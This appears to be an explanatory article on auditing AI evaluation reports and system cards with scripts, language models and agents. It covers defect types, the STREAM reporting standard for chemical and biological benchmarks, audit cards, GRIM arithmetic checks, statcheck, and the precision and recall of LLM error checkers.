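# Automated Auditing of AI Capability and Safety Evaluation Reports

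## What an evaluation report claims and what an audit of it checks

An AI evaluation report presents tests of an AI model and draws conclusions from them, usually about what the model can do and how dangerous it is. Automated auditing uses software, from short scripts to language models, to look for defects in these reports, such as missing information, wrong numbers, vague terms and conclusions that the evidence does not support.

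AI developers write many of these reports about their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each model release, covering that model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. It also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, each covering all of its models together. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards) is more than 200 pages long. Outside evaluators write reports too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, including documents from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and from the UK government's AI safety institute.

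Developers use the tests to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers as groups that need to know whether the promised safeguards exist. Few of them can rerun the tests, so most have to rely on the published report.

### From a test result to a decision

The argument of an evaluation report has four steps. Evaluators turn observations (answers, transcripts, passes and failures) into a score. They treat the score as a measure of a construct, the property they want to test for, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack. They use this measurement to support a claim about risk, then base a decision on that claim.

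The biological weapons part of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 contains all four. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks about acquiring a pathogen, above the 0.80 bar Anthropic had set for notable performance. The construct is CB-1 capability, Anthropic's term for the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded from these scores and other tests that the model may have reached it. Its claim about risk was that catastrophic risk is low but not negligible with safeguards in place. Its decision was to release Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

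Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others are sound. The score, for example, can depend on the version of the test software. Anthropic had updated the software for another virology test, one with images, and reported old and new results for two earlier models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems fair because all four scores are far above its bar for this test, the experts' average of 0.221. But a reader who wanted to know which model is better at virology would get a different answer from each version.

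The step from score to construct is harder to check. It depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what its users claim it measures. Anthropic has doubts about the construct validity of one of its own tests, which covers whether the model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene synthesis companies. The company is increasingly concerned that good results do not indicate that the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

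Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, trace much of this trouble to a missing stage. In their scheme, an evaluator defines a broad background concept precisely, builds an instrument to match the definition, and then measures. They argue that AI researchers appear to skip the definition and go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Jo and Wilson (2026) note in *Position* that most benchmarks report the average share of correct answers, and that treating this average as "capability" assumes every question is equally informative about it. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, drops that assumption, so two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates.

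The next step is from construct to claim, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes the two. Situational awareness, for instance, is a construct, and "Near-future AI is capable of situational awareness" is a claim about it. A test might measure the construct well in a current model without settling the claim about future ones.

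Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the whole structure into one line:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ for an inference from those scores, and $A$ for the assumptions that the inference requires. Broader inferences require more assumptions. We can infer how a model would do on new questions of the same kind if the test data are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and plentiful. Inferring ability at the task in general also requires that the questions describe the task, the data represent it, and the metric reflect success at it. Making a decision requires further assumptions about what people value and who might lose out.

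Freiesleben and Zezulka follow the measurement theorist Michael Kane in comparing the steps of an inference to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can be enough to bring down the inference. Sometimes a more modest inference survives. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image-classification benchmark, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The old scores were therefore still a decent guide to which model was better, even though they were a poor guide to absolute accuracy. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly warns against averaging the strengths and weaknesses of a case into a single risk score, because the average can hide a serious flaw.

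### Seven kinds of defect

*Missing information* is the absence of a detail that readers need to interpret or repeat a test. It is very common. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 published results and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. 96.5% of these groups lacked at least one basic setting, such as the sampling temperature or the prompt template. An auditor can find missing details by checking a report against reporting standards that list what to include.

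An *internal error* is a wrong number or a contradiction inside the report. The Mythos 5.1 card may contain one. In its summary of risk findings, Anthropic writes that "all the evaluations in this section were run on the final snapshot" of the model. A few pages later, it explains that several of the biology scores come from an earlier snapshot without safeguards, because the model's refusals would have lowered the scores. "This section" may have been meant to cover only the summary, so an auditor can flag the conflict but would need Anthropic to resolve it.

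Errors also differ in materiality, which is whether correcting them would change a conclusion or decision that rests on the report. After publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%, which presumably changed no conclusion or decision. On the same day it corrected its restatement of an earlier commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", and the added word changes which models the commitment covers.

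An *unreliable observation* is a recorded result that does not mean what the report's readers would think it means, because of a faulty grader, a broken test environment or a mislabelled run. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests Claude models against hidden malicious instructions, found that it had mislabelled some runs in its work for earlier system cards. It had labelled them "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without extended reasoning first, but the model had been thinking because a default setting had changed and the test code did not set the option explicitly. The earlier cards could have been internally consistent despite this error.

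An *ambiguous definition* is a term with several readings, where the conclusion may hold under only some of them. In the executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, CB-1 means that the model could "meaningfully help" someone "synthesize a known weapon". In the body, it means significant help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model could plausibly be useful for synthesis but much less so for deployment.

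An *unstated assumption* is a premise that a conclusion needs but the report does not state. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 reports they examined gave at least some justification for their methods or acknowledged limitations, but only 12 addressed assumptions.

An *unsupported inference* is a conclusion stronger than the stated evidence and reasonable premises allow. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of language models as manuscript reviewers, the researchers created a clear example by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods" without changing the results. Real cases are more open to dispute. The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate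 safety. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that tests for misaligned behaviour are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest.

The last two defects, unstated assumptions and unsupported inferences, are easy to confuse. A workable test is to try to repair the argument. If adding a reasonable premise makes the conclusion follow, the report has an unstated assumption, which someone should state and check. If the conclusion follows only from premises that no informed reader would grant, the inference is unsupported. People will sometimes disagree about which defect a report has because they disagree about which premises are reasonable.

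The seventh kind, *omitted evidence*, is the only one that cannot be established from the report alone. It covers relevant results that the evaluators had and left out. Readers can tell when a report leaves out a temperature setting, because every such test has one, but they cannot tell that an unfavourable experiment was run if the report never mentions it. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. An auditor needs the records behind the report to find out.

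### An invented passage

The following two sentences are an invented example about a fictional Model M, and they contain most of these problems.

> Model M solved 31% of 40 attack tasks, one attempt each, as graded by a language model. It therefore lacks the capability and poses low risk.

| Words in the passage | What looks suspect | Possible defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "31% of 40" | 31% of 40 is 12.4, which is not a whole number of tasks | Internal error |
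| "attack tasks" | Nothing on their source, their difficulty, or the tools and time M had | Missing information |
| "one attempt each" | Does one attempt show what M can do for an attacker who tries repeatedly? | Unstated assumption |
| "graded by a language model" | How often does the grader make mistakes? | Unreliable observation |
| "the capability" | Which one, and at what level of skill? | Ambiguous definition |
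| "therefore lacks" | M apparently solved almost a third of the tasks | Unsupported inference |
| "poses low risk" | No mention of attackers, targets or safeguards | Unstated assumption or unsupported inference |
| (no words) | Did the evaluators run other tests and leave them out? | Omitted evidence |

Some of these suspected problems may be harmless. The grader could be excellent, and the full report could define "the capability" earlier.

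### Reports, benchmarks, models and companies

People use the word "audit" for at least four activities in this area. An audit of a benchmark examines the test itself, for example whether its questions have correct answers. ImageNet gives each image one label, but Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the images have several plausible labels. An audit of a model examines its behaviour. Anthropic's "automated behavioral audit" of Mythos 5.1 is of this kind. It tests the model and supplies results for the system card, but does not check the card itself. An audit of a company is broader. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing, outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

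An audit checks whether a report gives readers adequate grounds for its conclusions, which is a narrower question than whether those conclusions are true. A sloppy report on a harmless model can still reach the right verdict, and a careful one can be wrong because it relied on a bad benchmark. The narrower an audit's criteria, the less its result shows about whether the report is right. Staufer and colleagues, for example, graded only how thoroughly evaluators reported their work, so a report that disclosed and justified having no review process would have earned full marks on review.

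Auditors cannot check some claims in an evaluation report without access to material outside it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a human audit, found that outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card, in part because they depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks. The auditors could identify the claims that needed checking but could not check them.

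### Three kinds of automated auditor

The simplest automated auditor is a script with fixed rules. It can look for an empty field, recompute a percentage, or compare two numbers that should match. Such a script would flag two pairs of numbers in the *Evaluation Cards* paper. The abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 stakeholder interviews, while the introduction gives 101,955 results and interviews with 12 stakeholders. The second difference may not be an error, since two people can sit in on one interview, but comparing the numbers can't rule that in or out.

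A language model that reads a report can notice that a definition has shifted between the summary and the body, or that a conclusion needs a premise the report doesn't give. But it can also miss defects and report ones that are not there. It may share weaknesses with the LLM judge, a language model whose separate role was to grade the original test. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It makes sense to validate an automated auditor in the same way.

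The third kind is an agent (a language model that can use tools) with access to the data and code behind the report. For the invented passage, a script could multiply 31% by 40, and a language model could check what "the capability" refers to. An agent could regrade the 40 transcripts and count the results. It could also have caught Gray Swan's mislabelled runs by checking whether the test code had set the thinking option. The agent's checks depend on someone granting access, and much of the relevant material is confidential.

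Precision and recall measure how well these auditors perform. Precision is the share of an auditor's findings that are real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that the auditor finds. The two can differ a lot for the same auditor. The language-model checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) had 83.2% precision on the mistakes it reported in 60 AI research papers, but 60.0% recall on 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. Those tests used research papers, and an auditor can make other kinds of mistakes on an evaluation report.

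## Missing information: checking a report against a reporting standard

Missing information is probably the easiest of the seven defects to look for automatically, because reporting standards list what a report should contain. An auditor turns each entry into a question, looks for the answer in the report, and records a finding if the answer is missing.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which test for knowledge and skills that could help someone make a weapon. It started from a checklist that one author had developed for analysing earlier reports. The three lead authors each extended the checklist independently, merged their drafts, and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two published reports,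 and the authors clarified the wording in response.

The result has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report must contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of test items |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The prompts, tools and sampling methods that evaluators used to draw out the model's abilities |
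| Model performance | 3 | A confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores on the same test, or the reason there are none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The results that would have changed the conclusion |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria. Some apply only if people graded the answers, and others only if a language model did. There are also separate criteria for tests with and without a human baseline.

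### From a criterion to questions

Each criterion has a minimum and a list of further details required for full credit. For example, to meet the minimum for validating an LLM judge, developers must state whether they compared the judge with human experts, with another automated grader, or with nothing. If they used experts, they must say how many and give their qualifications. For full credit, they must also report a measure of agreement and state whether the comparison covered the whole test.

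A report gets 1 point if it includes the minimum and all or most of the other details on the full-credit list. It gets 0.5 if it includes only the minimum, and 0 if it includes less. Details from the full-credit list usually earn no credit if part of the minimum is missing.

A machine can handle this criterion as a handful of smaller questions:

1. Did a language model grade free-form answers? If not, skip the rest.
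2. Does the report disclose whether anyone validated the judge?
3. If experts did, how many were there, and what were their qualifications?
4. Is there a measure of agreement?
5. Did the comparison cover all the answers or a subset?
6. If nobody validated the judge, is there an explanation?

A script can turn the answers into a grade, although someone has to decide first what counts as "most" of the full-credit details.

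Developers who never validated their judge can still earn full credit on the last question by admitting it and briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues intended this. They write that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, that a report on highly flawed evaluations can comply with it, and that nobody should use it directly to judge whether a model is safe.

Two of their other choices happen to suit automated auditing. They replaced vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with concrete ones, such as whether it gives the question writers' experience in the field. They also count only what is in the report itself, so the auditor has one document to search. A report fails the human baseline criterion, for example, if the baseline appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

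### What three reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they scored the reports by hand. They counted 23 criteria, which is the total if each pair of alternatives (human or automated grading, and tests with or without a baseline) is counted once.

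Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met for at least one test in one of the reports, and another eight were partly met. No report met the remaining seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria. In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

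These figures describe reports that are more than a year old and predate STREAM, not current system cards. Reed and colleagues chose the reports because they were among the most detailed of their time.

Some of the missing details were important. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues compared the model with published scores from human experts and found that it beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

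That test was the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and it caused a different problem in the o3 report. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, but not that the easier version might hide a difference between the models. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so an automated auditor that ignores dates would wrongly fault OpenAI for not following it.

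None of the three reports contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, and readers could not tell whether answering them required looking up facts or planning a procedure.

Scoring the reports took a lot of work. For most tests, two analysts independently graded every criterion and wrote down their reasons. They then met with the third author to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Only one analyst did the first pass on Gemini, for lack of time. The analysts felt some subjective judgement was unavoidable even with a detailed rubric. An automated auditor would face the same borderline cases, and we shouldn't expect it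 to agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

### Who ran the tests, and on what terms

STREAM is mostly about the tests. The audit card, a template from Staufer and colleagues, also covers the people and circumstances behind them. It has six features:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the results will be out of date;
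- how they ran the evaluation and interpreted the scores;
- what access to the model they had, and how much time, money and computing power;
- how they were chosen and paid, which bears on the integrity of the process;
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

Staufer and colleagues scored their 20 reports by hand on each feature, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The averages were 1.25 for what was evaluated, 1.15 for how, 1.10 for review and 0.75 for who. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and integrity 0.15. Only three reports had any information on integrity, and it tended to be about the people recruited for human baselines rather than the evaluators. No report explicitly gave conditions under which its results would become obsolete.

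This scale is harder to automate than STREAM's, because the line between "minimal" and "comprehensive" depends more on the grader. To automate it, one would first have to break each feature into specific questions. Even then, an auditor with only the report could confirm that the evaluators declared no conflict of interest, but not that the declaration is true.

### Checking one item

Opritoiu (2026), in *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, built an automated checker for machine-learning papers. For each question, a language model had to answer yes, no or not applicable, justify its answer, and copy out the exact sentence that supported a "yes". If it found no such sentence, it had to write "NONE". With a script added to verify the copying, a check of one item has four steps:

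1. The auditor retrieves every passage that might answer the question. It has to search the whole report, because STREAM lets developers describe some things once for all tests, such as the model version.
2. A language model copies out the words that answer the question, or reports that there are none.
3. A script looks for those words in the report, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks. If they aren't there, it rejects the answer.
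4. The language model compares the confirmed quotation with the minimum and full-credit lists, and grades the item.

Retrieval can fail if information is lost before the report reaches the language model. Opritoiu first tried converting the papers to plain text, but this removed charts and figures and made the checker less accurate. Converting evaluation reports would cause the same problem, since STREAM accepts results in a labelled graph.

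The third step, quotation checking, protects against invented evidence. Without it, a language model could make up a sentence about confidence intervals, mark the item as present, and miss a real defect. Quotation checking therefore mainly helps recall. It does little for precision, because false findings occur when the auditor overlooks information that is in the report and answers "none", which leaves no quotation to verify. The best an auditor can do in that case is search again in different words and list the passages it looked at, so that a person can quickly spot what it missed.

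The invented passage about Model M makes a good trial. STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to areas such as cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. If the passage were the whole report, seven of the items might come out like this:

| Item | Confirmed quotation | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of test items | "40 attack tasks" | 1 | Enough, unless the 40 come from a longer test |
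| Summary statistic | "solved 31%" | 0.5 | No reason for choosing this statistic |
| Uncertainty | "one attempt each" | 0 | Number of runs, but no confidence interval |
| Identity of the LLM judge | "graded by a language model" | 0 | Which language model? |
| Validation of the LLM judge | None | 0 | Nothing on whether anyone validated it |
| Elicitation | "one attempt each" | 0 | Nothing on prompts or tools |
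| Conclusions and their effect on decisions | "lacks the capability and poses low risk" | 0 | Conclusions, but no decision |

Six of the items have a confirmed quotation, but four of those six still score 0. An auditor that stopped after the third step and counted every confirmed quotation as a pass would badly overrate this report. The uncertainty item illustrates the scoring rule, because the number of runs is on the full-credit list and earns nothing without the interval.

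The summary statistic gets half a point even though 31% of 40 is not a whole number of tasks. This kind of checklist only covers whether a score is reported, so detecting an impossible score requires a different check.

### Answers that the authors supply themselves

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors fill in a reproducibility checklist that appears in the same document as the paper. An automated checker can therefore read the authors' answers instead of looking for the evidence.

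Opritoiu tested whether a language model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, would accept authors' checklist answers without checking them against the paper. In ten of the 30 cases, the checklist claimed that the paper had a valid link to its code, but the link did not exist. In another ten, the checklist claimed that the paper described its computing resources, but the text lacked the details. The last ten were controls, in which the checklist truthfully claimed that the paper described its experimental settings. The prompt warned the model, in capital letters, not to accept the authors' answers and to check for itself.

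The model quoted the false checklist in 8 of the 10 link cases and in half of the computing cases. In all ten controls it quoted the body of the paper. The warning did have some effect on the verdicts, since the model's justifications became more critical and it reached the right answer in 24 of the 30 cases, including at least 14 of the 20 where the checklist was false. But only deleting the checklist beforehand made the model rely on the paper's text alone.

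The quotation check described above would not have caught this, because a script searching the whole document would have found the copied words in the checklist. The script also has to check where the words appear and reject any that come from the checklist. Deleting the checklist is simpler and has the same effect.

This small study used research papers and only one model, so other models may behave differently. The situation could easily arise with evaluation reports, though, because McCaslin and colleagues provide a template for developers to fill in, and a company might reasonably attach a completed STREAM checklist to its system card. An auditor should set that checklist aside until it has graded the report, and then compare the two.

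In a second experiment, Opritoiu ran the checker on 76 accepted NeurIPS papers and compared its answers with human labels. It was right on 79% of papers for access to code and data, 80% for computing resources and 96% for experimental settings. The last figure may overstate how well the checker works, because if nearly all the papers gave their settings, a program that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well.

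Many of the errors on computing resources were false "no" answers, which would be false findings in an audit. Opritoiu had merged the three questions into one long prompt to stay within usage limits, and suspected that this made the model overlook details. That is a reason to ask about one item at a time, even though it takes more prompts.

### What a completeness score measures

Reuel and colleagues automated the search for missing information on a much larger scale. Their tool, Evaluation Cards (June 2026), combines three kinds of existing record instead of reading system cards from start to finish. These are descriptions of benchmarks, which another project generates with a language model from the benchmarks' papers and online repositories; a community database of test results; and catalogues of models. The software first matches different names for the same model or benchmark, then checks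 which of 28 fields (unrelated to STREAM's 28 criteria) have content for each benchmark. The completeness score, from 0 to 1, is the share of fields with content, with partial credit for partly filled fields.

The median score across 635 benchmarks was 10.7%, or three fields out of 28. Only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching description from the other project. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description averaged 93% and the rest 11%. The median therefore mostly reflects the missing descriptions. Some of the benchmarks without one may be poorly documented, while others may have a good paper that nobody has processed yet. An empty field in the database is thus weaker evidence of missing information than a failed search of the report itself.

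Even when a completeness score is accurate, readers may take a high score to mean that the evaluation was good. Careful teams do often write careful reports, but a company can also raise its score by writing more, without testing any better. Opritoiu cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which authors got past an automated checklist assistant with made-up justifications.

Language models can make this mistake too. In a third experiment, Opritoiu had the model read 40 papers and predict how independent researchers' attempts to reproduce their results had gone. It was right about 14 of them. Of the 23 papers for which the researchers had recorded a partial success, the model predicted a full success for 21. Opritoiu suggests that the model took a professional presentation as a sign that the code would work. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, but it shows that a model's reading of a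 paper can be a poor guide to whether the results can be reproduced.

Completeness has a more modest purpose than the objection assumes. A completeness score shows whether readers have the information they need to start judging an evaluation. Outsiders can't criticise a choice they don't know about. Because OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer version of the virology test, Reed and colleagues could point out that the tie between o3 and o1 might be an artefact of that version. Reuel and colleagues therefore list the missing fields and give no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings.

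This is a good reply for readers who look at the individual items, but it doesn't help those who see only a total. STREAM's points are easy to add up, and a company with 25 out of 28 would be tempted to advertise it. But McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so that company's report would fall short. An automated auditor would do better to publish the grade and quotation for each item and leave out the total.

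### Items that need a person

Many criteria ask for a reason, and a language model can usually tell whether a report gives one, but judging whether the reason is good is harder. Under STREAM, for example, developers who have no human baseline must explain why, and acceptable explanations include high costs, legal constraints and safety risks. If a company writes that recruiting experts would have been too expensive, the auditor can quote the sentence and mark the minimum as met. Someone who knows what such studies cost and what the company spends on testing has to decide whether to believe it. The same applies to a developer's explanation of why a test is a suitable measure of a dangerous ability.

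Some criteria apply only if something happened, such as a notable disagreement within the safety team about what the results meant. Developers are supposed to report any such disagreement or state that there was none. If they wrongly state that there was none, a checklist won't reveal the error, and someone would have to look at internal records.

People also need to judge whether a developer had a good reason to withhold a detail. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, sorts information into what to publish, what to share only with trusted experts and agencies, and what to keep private. It puts fully specified threat models, which set out who might misuse a model and how, in the middle tier. Elicitation details are also in that tier, although many of the experts consulted wanted those details public.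 A gap that counts against a report under STREAM could therefore be a deliberate precaution. Sample questions are generally in the public tier, with hazardous parts blacked out, so their absence from all three reports that Reed and colleagues scored is harder to excuse.

STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details without losing points if they confirm in the report that they gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the party provides a statement about them. An automated auditor can check that the statement is there, but a person has to judge whether the party was independent and saw enough to vouch for the work.

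How much a report should disclose may also depend on its conclusion. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because there should be less to hide and partly because outsiders need to be able to check the claim. Model M's evaluators make this claim, so on that view they would have little excuse for leaving out how they prompted the model and what tools it had.

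## Internal errors: wrong numbers and contradictions

An auditor needs arithmetic to notice that Model M cannot have scored 31% on 40 tasks, since that would mean passing 12.4 tasks. Other internal errors include totals that do not match their parts, text that disagrees with a table, and mislabeled figures. A script can check the arithmetic, but finding contradictions usually requires a language model or a person to judge whether two statements are about the same thing.

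All these checks test whether parts of a report agree with each other. A total can be correct even if a faulty grader produced the scores.

### Impossible percentages

The best-known check for impossible numbers is GRIM, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduced it for psychology papers. If every participant gives a whole number as an answer, the total is also a whole number, so only certain averages are possible. The same goes for tasks that a model either passes or fails. If a model attempts $N$ tasks once each and evaluators round its success rate to a whole percentage $P$, there must be a whole number of solved tasks $k$ such that

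$$\frac{P-0.5}{100}\,N \;\le\; k \;<\; \frac{P+0.5}{100}\,N$$

For Model M, $P$ is 31 and $N$ is 40, so $k$ would have to lie between 12.2 and 12.6. Twelve solved tasks give 30% and thirteen give 32.5%, so 31% is impossible.

Many wrong numbers still pass GRIM. With 40 tasks, any whole percentage ending in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 is possible if 32.5% can be rounded either up or down, so GRIM would miss a typo that turned 30% into 38%. The test gets weaker as the number of tasks grows, and with 100 or more tasks every whole percentage is possible. Reporting percentages to one decimal place raises that limit to about 1,000 tasks, which makes mistakes easier to find. Brown and Heathers give the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people make 29.0% and 247 make 29.2%.

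The verdict on Model M also depends on 40 tasks having been graded. Suppose the software for one task crashed, and the evaluators dropped that task from the results but forgot to change the 40 to 39. Twelve out of 39 is 30.8%, which rounds to 31%, so the percentage would be right and only the number of tasks would be wrong, which would not affect the conclusion. The passage doesn't contain enough information to confirm this, but an auditor with the data could count the graded transcripts.

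Brown and Heathers found explanations like this when they tried GRIM on real papers. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible number. They asked for the data behind 21 of these, and in nine cases the researchers supplied data or checked the numbers themselves. All nine had reporting errors, and several came from missing answers or misreported sample sizes. Brown and Heathers had also misread one article, treating a score as a single answer when it was an average of several, which makes more values possible.

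Evaluation reports are easy to misread in the same way because evaluators often let a model try each task several times. With five attempts at each of 40 tasks, 62 successes in 200 attempts would be exactly 31%. Partial credit can make GRIM inapplicable. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint, recommends stating the assumptions along with the result. For Model M, the finding would be that 31% is impossible if the evaluators graded each of the 40 tasks once, as solved or unsolved.

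A strict script would produce many harmless findings. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives survey results from 124 researchers who tried the tool before submitting papers to STOC, a computer science conference. Four of the six percentages are impossible for 124 people. Three (85.1%, 75.2% and 11.6%) would fit 121 people, and the other (55.8%) would fit 120. A few people probably skipped some questions.

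### Recomputing one number from others

Some reports contain enough information to recalculate their results. The program statcheck recalculates p-values in psychology papers. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below .05.

The program statcheck converts an article to plain text and searches for test results in American Psychological Association format. It then recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, and compares the result with the printed value. LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) gives the example of a t-test with a statistic of 1.91, 58 degrees of freedom and a reported p-value below .05. The recalculated p-value is .06, so the result is no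 longer significant.

The program allows for rounding. A test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of .055, but the unrounded statistic could have been almost 2.05, which would give .0498. The program therefore accepts "p < .05".

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles. Of the articles with test results that statcheck could read, about half had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that may have changed the statistical conclusion.

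Statcheck's performance is disputed, partly because it cannot read every result. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual check of 49 articles, it read only 67.5% of the results. It missed most results in tables, as well as those with an extra number in the middle. In a 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), Schmidt calculated a precision of 60.4% and a recall of 51.8%. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) found 85% precision and no missed errors, but only among 252 tests with complete results. If an auditor has to check a whole report, measures of its performance should include the results it cannot read.

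Running statcheck on a system card would probably achieve little, since developers mostly report percentages, often in tables. Recomputing reported numbers from one another is still useful. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reports how often the models responded harmlessly to harmful requests with extended reasoning, without it, and overall. The overall rate should be the average of the other two if both used the same number of prompts. For Opus 4, 97.92% and 98.94% average to 98.43%, which matches the table. For Sonnet 4, 98.59% and 99.40% average to 98.995%, which would normally round to 99.00%, but the table gives 98.99%. The two rates are already rounded, so this difference is not evidence of a mistake, and a script needs enough tolerance to accept it.

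### A language model that looks for contradictions

Rules like these work only for relationships that a programmer thought of in advance. A language model can also look for contradictions that nobody specified. For instance, the Correctness Checker in *To Err Is Human* found a robotics paper that gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Neither the checker nor a human reader could determine which number was right without more information.

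In the Checker's first main stage, GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes such as miscalculations, wrong formulas and contradictions. In the second, another GPT-5 model checks each item, removes those it considers false, and marks any mistake that could change the results or their interpretation. Separate components sort the mistakes into categories and suggest corrections. The whole process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

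The researchers ran the Checker on 2,500 papers from two AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. People checked 316 of the findings, from 60 papers, and 263 were real, which is the 83.2% precision given earlier. But the researchers chose those 60 only from papers where the Checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so precision could be different in papers without one.

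The Checker's 60.0% recall is for mistakes they planted in copies of five of their own papers. It did best on mathematics (66.7%), followed by tables and figures (61.9%), ordinary text (55.9%) and cross-references (53.8%). Evaluation reports contain few proofs and many tables, so the overall figure may slightly overstate the Checker's recall on them. Planting mistakes specifically to undermine a paper's conclusion is a different test.

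Many false findings came from errors in converting the papers to text. In one case the conversion lost a square root sign, and the Checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. A lost decimal point in a system card could cause a similar false finding. The researchers found these cases fairly easy to spot from the Checker's explanations, which is a good reason to print an explanation with every finding.

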